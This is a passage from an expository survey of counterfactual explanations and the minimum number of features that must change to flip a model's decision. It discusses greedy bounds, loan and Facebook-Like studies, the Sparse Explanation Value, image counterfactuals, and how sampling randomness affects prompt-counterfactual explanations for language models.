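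In the six-point example, the greedy search replaces a, then b, then c, so it needs three features to remove all six points. The largest single drop is 4, so the greedy set is at most 2.08 times the minimum size. The minimum, k(6), must therefore be two or three, and its true value is two.

When drops are not whole numbers, the bound depends on how close the search came to the target before its last step. If S′ is the greedy set just before that step, the final set has at most

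k(Δ) · (1 + ln[Δ / (Δ − g(S′))])

features. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same formula for the case where Δ is the largest possible drop.

This second bound can be very loose when the search almost reaches the target and then needs another feature. *Approximation Analysis of Influence Spread in Social Networks* (2010) constructs such a case. In a version with twelve features, replacing either of the first two lowers the score by just under 1, and replacing both lowers it by about 1.999. The other ten lower it by 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and each overlaps equally with both of the first two. The greedy search replaces these ten first, is still about 0.001 short of 1.999, and ends up replacing all twelve features, although the first two would be enough. For a drop of 1.75, the same search needs only three features, so a deletion curve can be close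 to the minimum for most of its length and far from it near the end.

A much better guarantee is unlikely. For set cover with Q points, the greedy factor is at most 1 + ln Q. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below ln Q by any fixed proportion.

The guarantee does not hold without submodularity. In the example where a and b each make the other redundant, the greedy search replaces five features to lower the score by 10, although {a, b} is enough. If there were a hundred features worth 0.1 points each instead of those five, it would replace all hundred. Scoring every pair first would find {a, b}, but would take 5,151 model runs.

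## What have studies of predictive models found?

Almost no studies have measured k(Δ) directly. Most fix one decision threshold, explain many instances and report the average number of features in each explanation. Instances lie at different distances from the threshold, so this average mixes many values of Δ. Repeating the study at another threshold wouldn't fix this. For example, raising a fraud threshold shortens the distance for each transaction the system still flags, but it also excludes the transactions that were closest to the old threshold, so the average could rise or fall.

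No study appears to have plotted the size of the smallest counterfactual explanation against the required change for a large set of instances. The direct evidence is one loan explained at two thresholds, removal curves for two Facebook users, and one photograph edited towards five target ages. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) defines a similar count for moving a data point into another cluster. The method ranks the features and counts how many, from the top down, must be free to change before the move is possible. The count can differ between target clusters, but it can't be plotted as a curve against the required change because clusters, unlike scores, have no order.

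### One loan at two thresholds

Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain four refusals from their Lending Club simulation in detail, all at the 23% threshold. The applicant for "Loan 4" wanted $12,372 more than the average loan and earned $15,065 less than the average borrower. (The paper's list of explanations for this loan repeats several of Loan 1's figures; these come from its comparison of replacement values.)

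With averages as replacement values, the Loan 4 refusal has fifteen explanations. Two are single features, the loan amount and income. Twelve are pairs that include at least one end of the applicant's credit-score range, and one is a set of four features.

If only the loan amount and income may change, the applicant in the earlier example of a stricter bank can change the decision at the 23% threshold by changing either one. At a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, both must change. Each feature's Shapley weight for the decision is 0.5 at both thresholds.

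The minimum size also rises from one to two if all twelve features may change. No other single feature reverses the refusal at 23%, so the loan amount and income must be the two strongest contributors. Neither is enough alone at 20.5%, so no other single feature is, but changing both is enough. This is a direct comparison of thresholds, but it covers only one applicant and two thresholds. The researchers don't give the applicant's score, so the two values of Δ are unknown, except that they differ by 2.5 points.

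Loan 1, the $28,000 application described earlier, has only six explanations. We can work out from the lists that it was further from the threshold:

- For Loan 4, it is enough to replace the credit history (39 months below average) and either end of the credit-score range (21 points below). Contributions to the log-odds add up, so averaging these two pairs shows that 39 months plus 10.5 points at each end would also be enough.
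- For Loan 1, replacing the credit history (92 months below average) and both ends of the range (16 points below) is not enough. Otherwise those three features would contain an explanation, and none of the six fits inside them.

Loan 1 therefore needed a larger change than Loan 4. Loan 4 was nearer the threshold and had more explanations, but the two applicants also differ in their features, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference in the number of explanations comes from distance to the threshold.

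### Different replacement values

In their second run, Fernández-Loría and colleagues replaced each feature with a value predicted from the applicant's other features. The gaps between the actual values and the replacements changed as follows:

| Loan | Amount, compared with average | Amount, compared with prediction | Income, compared with average | Income, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
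| 1 | +$16,122 | +$123 | −$9,065 | −$32,568 |
| 2 | +$15,722 | +$79 | −$9,065 | −$85,302 |
| 3 | +$6,672 | −$13 | −$27,065 | −$29,903 |
| 4 | +$12,372 | +$1 | −$15,065 | −$32,926 |

The loan amount disappears from every explanation. Loan 4 goes from fifteen explanations to one, which is income. Income is also the only explanation for Loans 1 and 2. Loan 3 has two explanations besides income, each with three features.

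The table doesn't support Fernández-Loría and colleagues' conclusion that these applicants asked for amounts that are common among similar borrowers. The regression that predicts the loan amount uses the monthly instalment, which practically determines the amount when every loan has the same interest rate and term. The gap would therefore be close to zero however unusual the request was. The two ends of the credit-score range also predict each other, and their gaps are zero for all four loans. Replacing a feature with a value predicted from the others hides any feature that has a near-duplicate among them.

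Each loan's Δ stayed the same in both runs. For Loan 1, k(Δ) is 1 in both runs even though the smallest explanation changes, so reporting only the number of features would hide the difference. The direction of an effect can also change. The Loan 4 applicant has one more credit line than average but one fewer than predicted, so their number of credit lines may count against them in one run and in their favour in the other.

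### A score just above the cut-off

In a second study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used data from 587,745 Facebook users in the United States. A logistic regression predicted whether a user was over 50 based on which of 10,822 pages they had "Liked". A fictitious advertiser targeted the 1% of users with the highest scores, which meant a cut-off score of 41.1%.

One targeted user was actually 34, had Liked 64 pages and had a score of 42%. The researchers give five explanations, each consisting of a single Like: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen and Brain Pickings. Removing any one of these Likes would stop the advertisement.

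The required change is only about 0.9 percentage points, or 0.04 in log-odds. Any Like that contributes at least that much is an explanation by itself. The user can therefore infer from the five explanations that each of these Likes contributes at least 0.04, but one could contribute ten times as much as another.

The study has only one cut-off, so we have to infer what others would do. Suppose the score is exactly 42% and only five Likes raise it, by 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05 in log-odds. These contributions are invented, but the first cut-off is the study's:

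| Cut-off | Drop needed in log-odds | One-Like explanations | Two Likes | Three Likes | Four Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.1% | 0.037 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.083 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 38% | 0.167 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 35% | 0.296 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the distance to the threshold is small, explanations are short and a weak feature can be an explanation by itself. A small distance doesn't always produce the most explanations, since the total here is highest at 38%. At 41.1%, the strongest Like looks no different from the weakest. At 35%, the strongest Like is in all three explanations and the weakest is in only two.

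The researchers also explained 500 targeting decisions and found that explanations were longer for users with more Likes, though still short. These users also differ in how far they are from the cut-off, and the results don't separate the effect of distance from the effect of having more Likes. The search settings also affect explanation length. When the researchers penalised obscure pages, one user's first explanation grew from two Likes to four.

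### Removing Likes one at a time

The closest thing to a measured k(Δ) comes from earlier work on the same kind of data. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2016) examines how many Likes a user would have to hide to stop a model from inferring a personal trait. It covers 23 traits in a dataset of 164,883 people.

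For two users, the researchers plot the predicted probability of being gay as they remove Likes one by one, starting with the Like that has the largest effect. The main model is a logistic regression on 100 weighted sums of Likes, so each Like makes a fixed contribution to the log-odds. Removing Likes in this order therefore gives the smallest set for every possible drop, and each curve shows that user's entire k(Δ). One user's probability falls sharply within ten removals, while the other's hardly changes. The researchers use the two curves to motivate their method and don't provide curves for other users.

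The main results use a single cut-off, which flags the 10% of users with the highest scores for each trait. Users had to hide 7.5 Likes on average to fall below it, usually 2% to 4% of the Likes they displayed. The average was 5.5 for a logistic regression on the Likes themselves and 50.6 for naive Bayes, a model that treats Likes as independent pieces of evidence. When Likes are correlated, naive Bayes counts the same evidence several times, so users have to hide many more of them.

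Users who had the trait needed to hide 9.9 Likes on average, compared with 5.6 for those the model had flagged by mistake. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because people who have a trait tend to show it in many of their Likes. Such people probably also score further above the cut-off, but the averages don't show how much of the difference is due to their higher scores. The researchers say their results "hold qualitatively" at other cut-offs but don't give the figures.

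Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) also used Facebook Likes in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*. They set cut-offs that flagged between 4.6% and 7.9% of users, depending on the trait, and found average explanation sizes of two to eight Likes. For predictions that a user is female, the average was six, compared with about ten in the main model of Chen and colleagues. These two averages do not show the effect of the cut-off alone, because the users also differed. Those in the earlier data for this trait, men included, had 209 Likes on average, while the women in the later data had 112. Each average also covers a different group of flagged users.

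### The Sparse Explanation Value

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the minimum size to measure how simply a model's decisions can be explained. Its *Sparse Explanation Value*, or SEV, has two forms. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the instance's features that must be set to reference values to flip the decision, which is k(Δ) at the decision threshold. SEV⁺ starts from the reference values and is the smallest number of features that must be set to the instance's own values to bring back the original decision. Those features form a smallest sufficient set.

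In their example, a model gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has no education beyond high school. SEV⁺ is 1, because a large loan alone is enough to make the reference applicant high risk. SEV⁻ is 2, because replacing the loan amount alone isn't enough to reverse the rating, and housing or education must change too.

Sun and colleagues trained four kinds of model on each of six datasets, using each feature's mean or most common value as the reference. On German credit data with 20 features, the average SEV⁻ was between 1.29 and 1.74. On US census data, where the models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, it was about 1.2. On home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, it was about 4.

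These values were computed with a fixed threshold, so they are only indirect evidence about other required changes. An average of 1.2 means that replacing one feature would reverse most of the decisions. This could be because the scores lie close to the threshold or because single features have large effects. Only large effects would keep k(Δ) low as Δ grows.

Sun and colleagues also excluded some features from explanations. Without age and sex, 34.4% of the positive predictions in a dataset on reoffending had no explanation, because changing the remaining five features could not lower the model's output by the required amount. The average SEV⁻ was 3.20.

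They then retrained the model to make its decisions easier to explain. For each positive prediction, the training penalty rises with the lowest score that replacing one feature can achieve, as long as that score is above the decision threshold. Retraining cut the share without an explanation to 3.4% and the average to 1.28, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65. But lowering the score further below the threshold does not reduce the penalty. Training therefore pushes k(Δ) towards 1 at the current decision threshold, and a slightly larger required change could still take several features.

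Later work on SEV has concentrated on the reference values. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, compare several references for one FICO applicant:

| Reference | Features replaced |
|---|---|
| Population average | 3 |
| Centre of the nearest cluster of applicants with the other outcome | 3 |
| A reference moved slightly to lower the model's score | 2 |
| Nearest leaf of a decision tree with the other outcome | 1 |

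The method in the last row works only for decision trees, so that row may differ from the others in its model as well as its reference. In the third row, moving the reference makes each replacement lower the score further, so fewer features need to be replaced for the same Δ. For a fixed instance and reference, a greater distance to the threshold can never lower the number of features that must be replaced. The researchers write that instances further from the decision boundary tend to have a lower SEV⁻, but their method moves the reference, not the instance.

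They also want explanations to describe believable people. Giving a 21-year-old a 15-year credit history might reverse a refusal, but that person would have started borrowing at six. If the flipped instance is too unusual, they keep replacing features until it resembles typical members of the other class. The resulting explanation can be larger than k(Δ) and may not be irreducible, because the extra features are replaced to make the instance plausible, not to change the score.

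### One face at five target ages

Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, varied how much the prediction had to change. To explain a model that predicts a number from an image, they generate a new image whose prediction is close to a chosen target. Both of their methods use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in steps. AC-RE changes pixels and uses the diffusion model to filter out unnatural changes. Diff-AE-RE changes a compact code for the image's main features and rebuilds the image from that code.

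They tested the methods on synthetic pictures of a square, where the model predicts how red the square is, and on photographs of faces, where it predicts age. Most of the face experiments used one target per person: 80 for young people and 10 for old people. But for one face, with a predicted age of 20, the researchers tried a series of targets. Diff-AE-RE made these changes:

| Target age | Main changes |
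|---|---|
| 10 | darker, rounder eyes; darker hair and skin; slimmer neck |
| 20 | none |
| 40 | an added earring; a different smile and nose |
| 60 | stronger versions of the changes at 40; jaw, neck, hair and wrinkles |
| 80 | thinner lips and eyebrows; rounder chin; even wider neck |

Ha and Bender conclude that which features change depends on the region of the prediction, and that larger shifts need larger changes to recognisable features, such as the shape of the jaw. From 40 to 80, the changes seem to build on each other, much like nested explanations.

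This is weak evidence about size, however, because the researchers compared the pictures of one face by eye and with maps of the changed pixels, and didn't count the changed features at each target. The changes also didn't simply grow with the distance. The target age of 10 was only ten years away, but reaching it darkened the whole image, while the changes for the older targets looked sparser. Increases and decreases in predicted age may therefore need separate curves.

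The researchers also say that sparse counterfactuals are harder to find for regression models than for classifiers. Their counts give mixed support. Out of 40 facial attributes, AC-RE changed 2.68 on average and Diff-AE-RE changed 3.61. The classifier method that AC-RE adapts changed 2.94 or 3.20, depending on the version. AC-RE's low count may be misleading, because a second age model's predictions agreed less with its edits than with those of Diff-AE-RE. Some of AC-RE's pixel changes may have shifted the original model's prediction without making the face look much older or younger.

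Accessories such as the earring are a spurious sign of age. For the face in the table, an auditor who looked only at the target of 10 would have seen no evidence that the model relied on them. Diff-AE-RE often added glasses as well. When the researchers edited glasses into other photographs, the predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case.

### Pixels that preserve the model's confidence

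Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set the required confidence as a share of c, the classifier's original confidence in the image's class. A set of pixels is *δ-sufficient* if the image keeps its class with a confidence of at least δ·c when everything else is masked, and no smaller part of the set is enough. If c is 0.6 and δ is 0.5, the visible pixels must produce a confidence of at least 0.3. The confidence may fall by at most (1 − δ)·c, so a higher δ allows a smaller drop.

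A set is *necessary* if masking it changes the class, so a necessary set is an explanation in the sense used here. A set is *complete* if it is both sufficient and necessary and contains no smaller set that is both. The definition of a δ-complete set also requires a confidence of at least δ·c in the new class after masking, but the published algorithm checks only the confidence in the original class.

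A model classifies one photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small sufficient set of pixels preserves the class with a confidence of only 0.04, while a complete set reaches 0.757, more than the whole image. Kelly and Chockler then reveal more pixels, which they call *adjustment pixels*, and in this case these lower the confidence to exactly 0.6. The resulting set covers 82% of the image.

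Showing a model more of an image can change the class it predicts. In a photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels is enough for the model to classify the image correctly, but adding a few more pixels (the paper says 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the prediction to a newt. The model's confidence in the correct class therefore does not always rise with the number of visible pixels.

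Across three classifiers and three collections of images, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average, and *1-complete* sets covered about 53%. A 1-complete set must be necessary as well as sufficient, and it must match the original confidence to four decimal places rather than just reach it. The difference in size combines the effects of all these requirements, so it does not show that the class depends on a few pixels and the confidence on half the image.

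The sizes are also upper bounds, because the algorithm adds pixels in order of their estimated influence on the class and could miss smaller sets. When Kelly and Chockler took the order from LIME, a method that assigns importance weights, sufficient sets grew from 4% to 14% of the image, while 1-complete sets stayed at about 54%. The order seems to matter much more for the small sets than for the large ones.

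Their main results compare only these two requirements, not a series of values of δ, so we can only infer how size changes between them. A follow-up paper, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), uses such pixel sets to edit medical images. For a brain scan that a classifier has labelled tumour-free, the method finds a similar scan labelled as showing a tumour and takes the pixel values that explain that label. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the first scan towards these values until the label changes, and tries a larger rectangle if it doesn't. The required change is always a change of class, although recording the score after each shift would also show how much editing is needed for smaller changes in the score.

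## What does a threshold mean when a language model's output is random?

The definitions so far all assume that an input gets one score. This doesn't hold for a language model, because it picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random, with some tokens more likely than others. The same prompt can produce a cheerful story on one run and a grim one on the next. If someone deletes a word from the prompt and the story turns cheerful, the change may be due to the deletion or to chance.

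Goethals and colleagues deal with this randomness by explaining a prompt's outputs as a group. They run the prompt many times, score each output with a classifier, and combine the scores into one number, such as the average or the share of outputs that the classifier flags. A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* is an irreducible set of prompt parts whose masking moves this number across a threshold. *What If the Prompt Were Different?* (Goethals, Sedoc and Provost, 2025), a workshop paper, first outlined the idea. The 2026 paper improves the algorithm and adds new experiments.

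These explanations describe the language model and the classifier together. The classifier scores only the output, so a hostile prompt doesn't count against the model if the answer is mild. But masking a word might change the style of the output in a way that makes the classifier score it wrongly, and the word would then appear in an explanation because of that error.

### Choosing what to measure

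The researchers' first example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which they ran 100 times. Most of the stories had negative sentiment but some had positive, so we can't say that removing "horrible" changes the sentiment from negative to positive. But the average sentiment was below zero with the word and above zero without it, so {horrible} is an explanation if the requirement is a positive average.

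A few stories were still very negative without the word, so someone who wants very negative stories to be rare could reach a different conclusion. Removing "horrible" may be enough if "rare" means one story in ten, but if it means one in a thousand, the explanation would probably need more words. There may also be no explanation, because a model that writes enough stories about dogs will sometimes write one in which the dog dies.

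The average and the share can even disagree about which of two words matters. Suppose that sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and that any output below −0.5 counts as very negative:

| Word masked | Sentiment of ten outputs | Average | Very negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | eight at 0.8, two at −0.9 | 0.46 | 2 of 10 |
| b | all ten at −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 of 10 |

If the average has to be positive, {a} is valid and {b} is not, but the reverse is true if no output may be very negative. Switching from an average to a share therefore replaces the score itself rather than raising or lowering Δ, so we can't draw any certain conclusion about k(Δ) for one score from k(Δ) for the other.

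A share also involves two cut-offs. In this example, the first is −0.5, which determines which outputs count as very negative, and the second is the largest share of very negative outputs the user will accept. Lowering the second cut-off raises Δ, but moving the first changes the score itself.

Goethals and colleagues leave these choices to the user. For example, if a prompt leads to toxic text 3% or 4% of the time, they suggest ignoring the average toxicity and requiring that practically no output be toxic.

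### How PCE-1 searches

Their algorithm, PCE-1, works as follows:

1. Run the original prompt several times and calculate the combined score. If it already meets the requirement, stop.
2. Mask one part of the prompt with underscores, run the masked prompt the same number of times and score it. Do this for every part.
3. Record each part that is enough by itself as an explanation, starting with the one that gives the lowest score.
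4. Form sets from the remaining parts. Put pairs first, then triples and so on. Within each size, start with the sets whose members gave the lowest scores.
5. Test the sets in this order. Record each one that is enough, and cross off every larger set that contains it.
6. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

PCE-1 tests a set only after all the smaller sets inside it have failed. The explanations it finds are therefore irreducible without pruning, and the first is also a smallest one, provided the measured scores are right.

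With ten runs per test, the first two steps take 110 outputs for a ten-word headline, and testing all 45 word pairs would take another 450. The published algorithm accepts only scores below the threshold, but the published results also include scores equal to it. A threshold of 5/10 in the case studies therefore means a score of 5/10 or lower.

### Three case studies

The researchers tested two models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with eight billion parameters and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 with one billion. Both are small, and anyone can download their weights. Larger commercial models may respond differently to the same prompts, especially to underscores.

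| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Story sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts masked | words | words | sentences |
| Runs per test | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Score | share right-leaning | share toxic | average negative sentiment |
| Threshold | 5/10 | 5/100 | 0.00 |
| Explanations per prompt, LLaMA | 3.06 | 5.00 | 2.47 |
| Explanations per prompt, OLMo | 4.77 | 4.43 | 2.40 |
| Average length, LLaMA | 1.12 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
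| Average length, OLMo | 1.04 | 1.15 | 2.22 |

In the political study, the prompts were news headlines and the models wrote the stories. The researchers picked headlines whose stories a classifier usually labelled right-leaning, though they could equally have studied left-leaning ones. For "TikTok Sues U.S. Government Over Law Forcing Sale or Ban", nine of LLaMA's ten stories leaned right. Masking either "TikTok" or "Ban" reduced that number to zero. Other explanations are harder to make sense of because they consist of words such as "to", "on" or "in".

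To test whether the explanations had picked up real patterns, the researchers took the twenty words that were most frequent in the explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines. Among headlines not yet analysed, OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time for the 100 with the most of these words, and 38.3% for 100 random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms reduced the 49.8% to 31.4%. This is good evidence that some of the words matter, and it doesn't depend on underscores. But it averages over twenty words, so it can't confirm any one explanation.

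For toxicity, the researchers ran 1,000 sentence beginnings through each model 100 times and explained those that most often led to toxic text. Toxic text was rare. OLMo produced it 0.6% of the time overall, and the highest rate for any prompt was 27 in 100.

The researchers masked whole sentences because the story prompts were long. One passage uses dog ownership to argue about rights. Masking two sentences that call interference with dog ownership immoral lowers LLaMA's average negative sentiment from 0.96 to 0.00. For a passage about the death penalty, masking only the instruction "Finish the following story." lowers the average from 1.00 to 0.00.

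The paper lists five explanations for these two passages, and four of them bring the average to 0.00. Stories of mixed mood would rarely average 0.00. The sentiment analyser gives 0 to a text in which it finds no positive or negative words, so the masked prompts may have produced neutral text or hardly any text. If the requirement were −0.1 instead of 0.00, only one of the five explanations would meet it.

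The average lengths don't show that changing sentiment takes twice as much as changing toxicity. The story explanations count sentences, and two sentences may contain forty words. The required changes also differ. A headline that scores 8/10 has to drop by 30 percentage points, a toxic prompt that scores 9/100 has to drop by only four, and a story prompt that scores 0.96 has to cross almost half of the sentiment scale.

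The search settings also lower the average lengths. PCE-1 records single words first and stops at five explanations, so a prompt with five single-word explanations contributes an average length of 1, however many longer ones it has. Prompts for which the search finds nothing contribute no length, although they may be the ones that need the largest sets.

### One headline under a stricter requirement

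Each case study uses one threshold, but the paper gives the score each explanation reached, so we can also judge the results by a stricter one. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", eight of ten stories leaned right with both models.

| Model | Words masked | Score | Meets 5/10? | Meets 2/10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | RFK | 3/10 | yes | no |
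| LLaMA | accusation, after | 3/10 | yes | no |
| OLMo | Trump | 0/10 | yes | yes |
| OLMo | Democrat | 0/10 | yes | yes |
| OLMo | accusation | 0/10 | yes | yes |
| OLMo | challenges | 1/10 | yes | yes |
| OLMo | to | 1/10 | yes | yes |

Moving the threshold from 5/10 to 2/10 doubles Δ, from 30 to 60 percentage points. All five of OLMo's explanations meet the new threshold, so its minimum size is still 1. Neither of LLaMA's does. The search found fewer than five explanations for LLaMA, so it must have recorded every individual word that reached 5/10, and "RFK" was the only one. By these measurements, LLaMA's minimum size rises from 1 to at least 2, if any set reaches 2/10.

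The results don't show which set that would be. "RFK" and one other word might be enough, but PCE-1 never tests such a pair at a threshold of 5/10, because "RFK" already works alone. We would have to run the search again to find explanations for the stricter requirement.

OLMo's stories leaned right for 38% of random headlines, but masking any of these five words, even "to", brings the rate for this headline far below that. OLMo also averaged 4.77 explanations per headline, close to the limit of five. Since masking so many different words has this effect, the underscore itself may be causing it. It could make the headline look like a fill-in-the-blank exercise instead of the start of a news story. Inserting an underscore without removing any words would test this.

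### How often chance produces an explanation

A score of 3/10 is only an estimate of the true share, meaning the share over an unlimited number of runs. If the true share is p, the probability of exactly m right-leaning stories in n runs is

C(n, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m runs out of n. For ten runs, this gives:

| True share after masking | Chance of a score below 5/10 | Chance of 5/10 or less |
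|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 60% | 17% | 37% |
| 70% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 3% |

A masked headline with a true share of 60% does not meet the requirement, but it scores below 5/10 about 17% of the time. The toxicity study used 100 runs, but its threshold is so low that small differences still matter. A masked prompt with a true rate of 6% scores below 5/100 about 28% of the time, and 5/100 or less about 44% of the time.

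An average over several outputs can also cross a threshold by chance. Suppose the sentiment scores of individual stories have a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of ten stories then has a standard error of 0.19, so a masked prompt whose true average is 0.1 will score 0 or less about 30% of the time.

Chance can also hide a real explanation. A masked headline with a true share of 40% scores 6/10 or more 17% of the time, and PCE-1 then misses it. But a search that tests many sets and keeps every one that succeeds will also keep some that succeed only by chance. If no word in a ten-word headline has any effect, the true share is 80% whatever is masked. There is still a 28% chance that masking at least one of the ten words gives a score of 5/10 or less, and a 78% chance that masking at least one of the 45 pairs does. Noise can therefore make pairs look more effective than single words because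 there are more of them. It can also make k(Δ) look too small, since the search stops before trying larger sets if a single word succeeds by chance.

Selecting extreme prompts makes this worse. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 toxicity prompts have a true rate of 3%, which already meets the requirement. About four of them will score 6/100 or more by chance, and a researcher looking for toxic prompts will pick out those four. Masking an irrelevant word leaves the true rate at 3%, so the new score has a 92% chance of being 5/100 or less, and almost every word in the prompt would look like an explanation.

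PCE-1 scores the original prompt before masking anything, which removes some of these cases if the outputs are new. For example, one of the selected toxicity prompts has published scores of 5/100 for LLaMA and 2/100 for OLMo, so the search stopped at that step for both models.

Selection may also have affected a follow-up test on the story prompts, because prompts chosen for their negative stories would tend to score lower on a second run even with no changes. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered OLMo's average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences also lowered it, to 0.31. In 31.6% of cases, the random sentence was also in an explanation, which would narrow the gap between the two results. The researchers add that the chatbot may have made the sentences more cheerful when it paraphrased them.

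Very low scores are much harder to get by luck. If the true rate is 6%, a score of 4/100 occurs 13% of the time, but 0/100 occurs only 0.2% of the time. OLMo's continuations of "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a" were toxic in 24 of 100 runs. Masking "for" reduces this to 0, masking "forcing" to 1 and masking "a" to 4. PCE-1 treats all three words as explanations, but we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3% after masking "for", and only that it is below 9% after masking "a".

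### Requiring confidence

One remedy is to count a set as valid only if we can be 95% confident that the true share after masking meets the threshold. This means that if the true share were exactly at the threshold, a score as low as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time.

With ten runs and a threshold of 50%, only scores of 0/10 and 1/10 are low enough. A score of 2/10 is slightly too high, because 2/10 or less occurs 5.5% of the time when the true share is 50%. With 100 runs, 41/100 is low enough. The measured score must therefore be below the threshold by a margin that shrinks as the number of runs grows. For the toxicity threshold of 5%, only 0/100 and 1/100 are low enough with 100 runs.

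A search that tests ten words has ten chances to be wrong. Allowing each word an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5% keeps the total at or below 5%. Applied to the RFK headline, these rules give the following results:

| Requirement | LLaMA | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score of 5/10 or less | RFK; accusation + after | all five words |
| True share at most 50%, 95% confidence for each set | none | all five words |
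| True share at most 50%, 95% confidence for ten words together | none | Trump, Democrat, accusation |
| True share at most 20%, 95% confidence for each set | none | none |

The last row is empty because ten runs can't establish a true share of 20% or less. Even if the true share is 20%, ten runs will include no right-leaning outputs 11% of the time. Establishing a share that low would take at least fourteen runs, none of them right-leaning.

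We also can't be sure that LLaMA's explanation {accusation, after} is irreducible, which requires that neither word is enough alone. Each word must have scored at least 6/10 alone, or PCE-1 would have recorded it. But a word with a true share of 50% would score 6/10 or more 38% of the time, so either word might be enough. To be 95% confident that a word is not enough, we would need it to score at least 9/10.

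A set can therefore be valid, not valid or undecided, and with ten runs many sets will be undecided. Running every test 100 times would take a lot of compute. Screening the sets with ten runs and then retesting the promising ones with 100 new runs takes less. Because the second test uses new outputs, passing the first by chance doesn't make a set more likely to pass the second.

### Fixed or fresh randomness

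PCE-1 makes new random draws on every run. Another reading of the question "what would the output have been?" is to keep the random draws from the original run and change only the prompt. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes two research groups that take this approach, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, using a sampling method that lets them reuse the original draws. Beckers argues that the right general approach is simply to run the model again on the new prompt.

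Suppose that 20% of stories are positive when the prompt includes "horrible" and 70% are positive when it doesn't. Take one story that was positive with the word in the prompt. If the word is removed and the model runs again with fresh draws, the new story has a 70% chance of being positive, the same as any other run without the word. With fixed draws, the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. One method could keep every such story positive and another could keep none of them positive, although both would produce the same 20% and 70% overall.

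Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what people mean when they ask about a language model. The time of day might set the random numbers, for example, but nobody wants an explanation that changes with the time. Fresh draws also work with any model a user can run, whereas fixed draws require access to the sampling process. The particular method the two groups use also favours outputs close to the original, which makes it harder to find the changes a counterfactual explanation needs.

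The dispute matters less for explanations based on a share or an average. Over many runs, both approaches give a masked prompt the same share of toxic or right-leaning outputs, so the same sets are valid. Fixed draws could still make the measurement more precise when the requirement is a drop from the original score, because the original and masked prompts would have some random error in common, which would cancel out. This doesn't help with a fixed threshold such as 5/10, because only the masked prompt's score counts.

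### When the search finds nothing

PCE-1 found no explanation for LLaMA on four of the headlines in the published results. All four scored 10/10, so they needed the largest possible change. Goethals and colleagues point out that a search can fail because the model leans one way by default, whatever the prompt, in which case the cause lies in the model rather than the prompt.

The search may also have run out of time. One of the four headlines, about layoffs at Tesla, has 15 words and 32,767 possible sets of words to mask, far too many to test in 60 seconds. Masking the whole headline would be a quick check. If that meets the requirement, an explanation exists, but if it doesn't, a smaller set might still work. Searching for longer wouldn't fully solve the problem, because with ten runs per test, chance alone would eventually produce a false explanation.

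Even when there really is no explanation, the prompt may still affect the output. Suppose the stories a model writes from a headline lean right 80% of the time, and no masking of the headline can bring this below 30%. The headline has an explanation at a threshold of 50% but none at 20%. Its words account for most of the 80%, but the part that remains under every masking comes from the model's default behaviour.

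## What do several thresholds together reveal about the inputs behind an output?

Many tools explain an output by giving each feature an importance weight, a single number for its effect. A weight for the score doesn't depend on the required change, so it is the same at every threshold, while a counterfactual explanation holds only over a range of thresholds. The fraud example is small enough to compare weights and explanations in full. Its features 1 and 2 are warning signs, and feature 3 is the foreign location.

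### One set of weights for four regimes

The best-known weights are Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate them, we set every feature to its replacement value, restore the features one at a time, and note how much each one raises the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. Fernández-Loría and colleagues list the six orders for the fraud score:

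| Order of restoring | Rise from 1 | Rise from 2 | Rise from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The averages add up to the full score of 22. Feature 3 has the largest average, although it appears in no explanation for a drop of more than 21.

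We can also calculate Shapley values for the decision, counting 1 while the system still flags the transaction and 0 once it doesn't. For the bank that flags every score of 1 or more, this gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the foreign location correctly gets no weight. The same calculation for the other regimes gives different weights:

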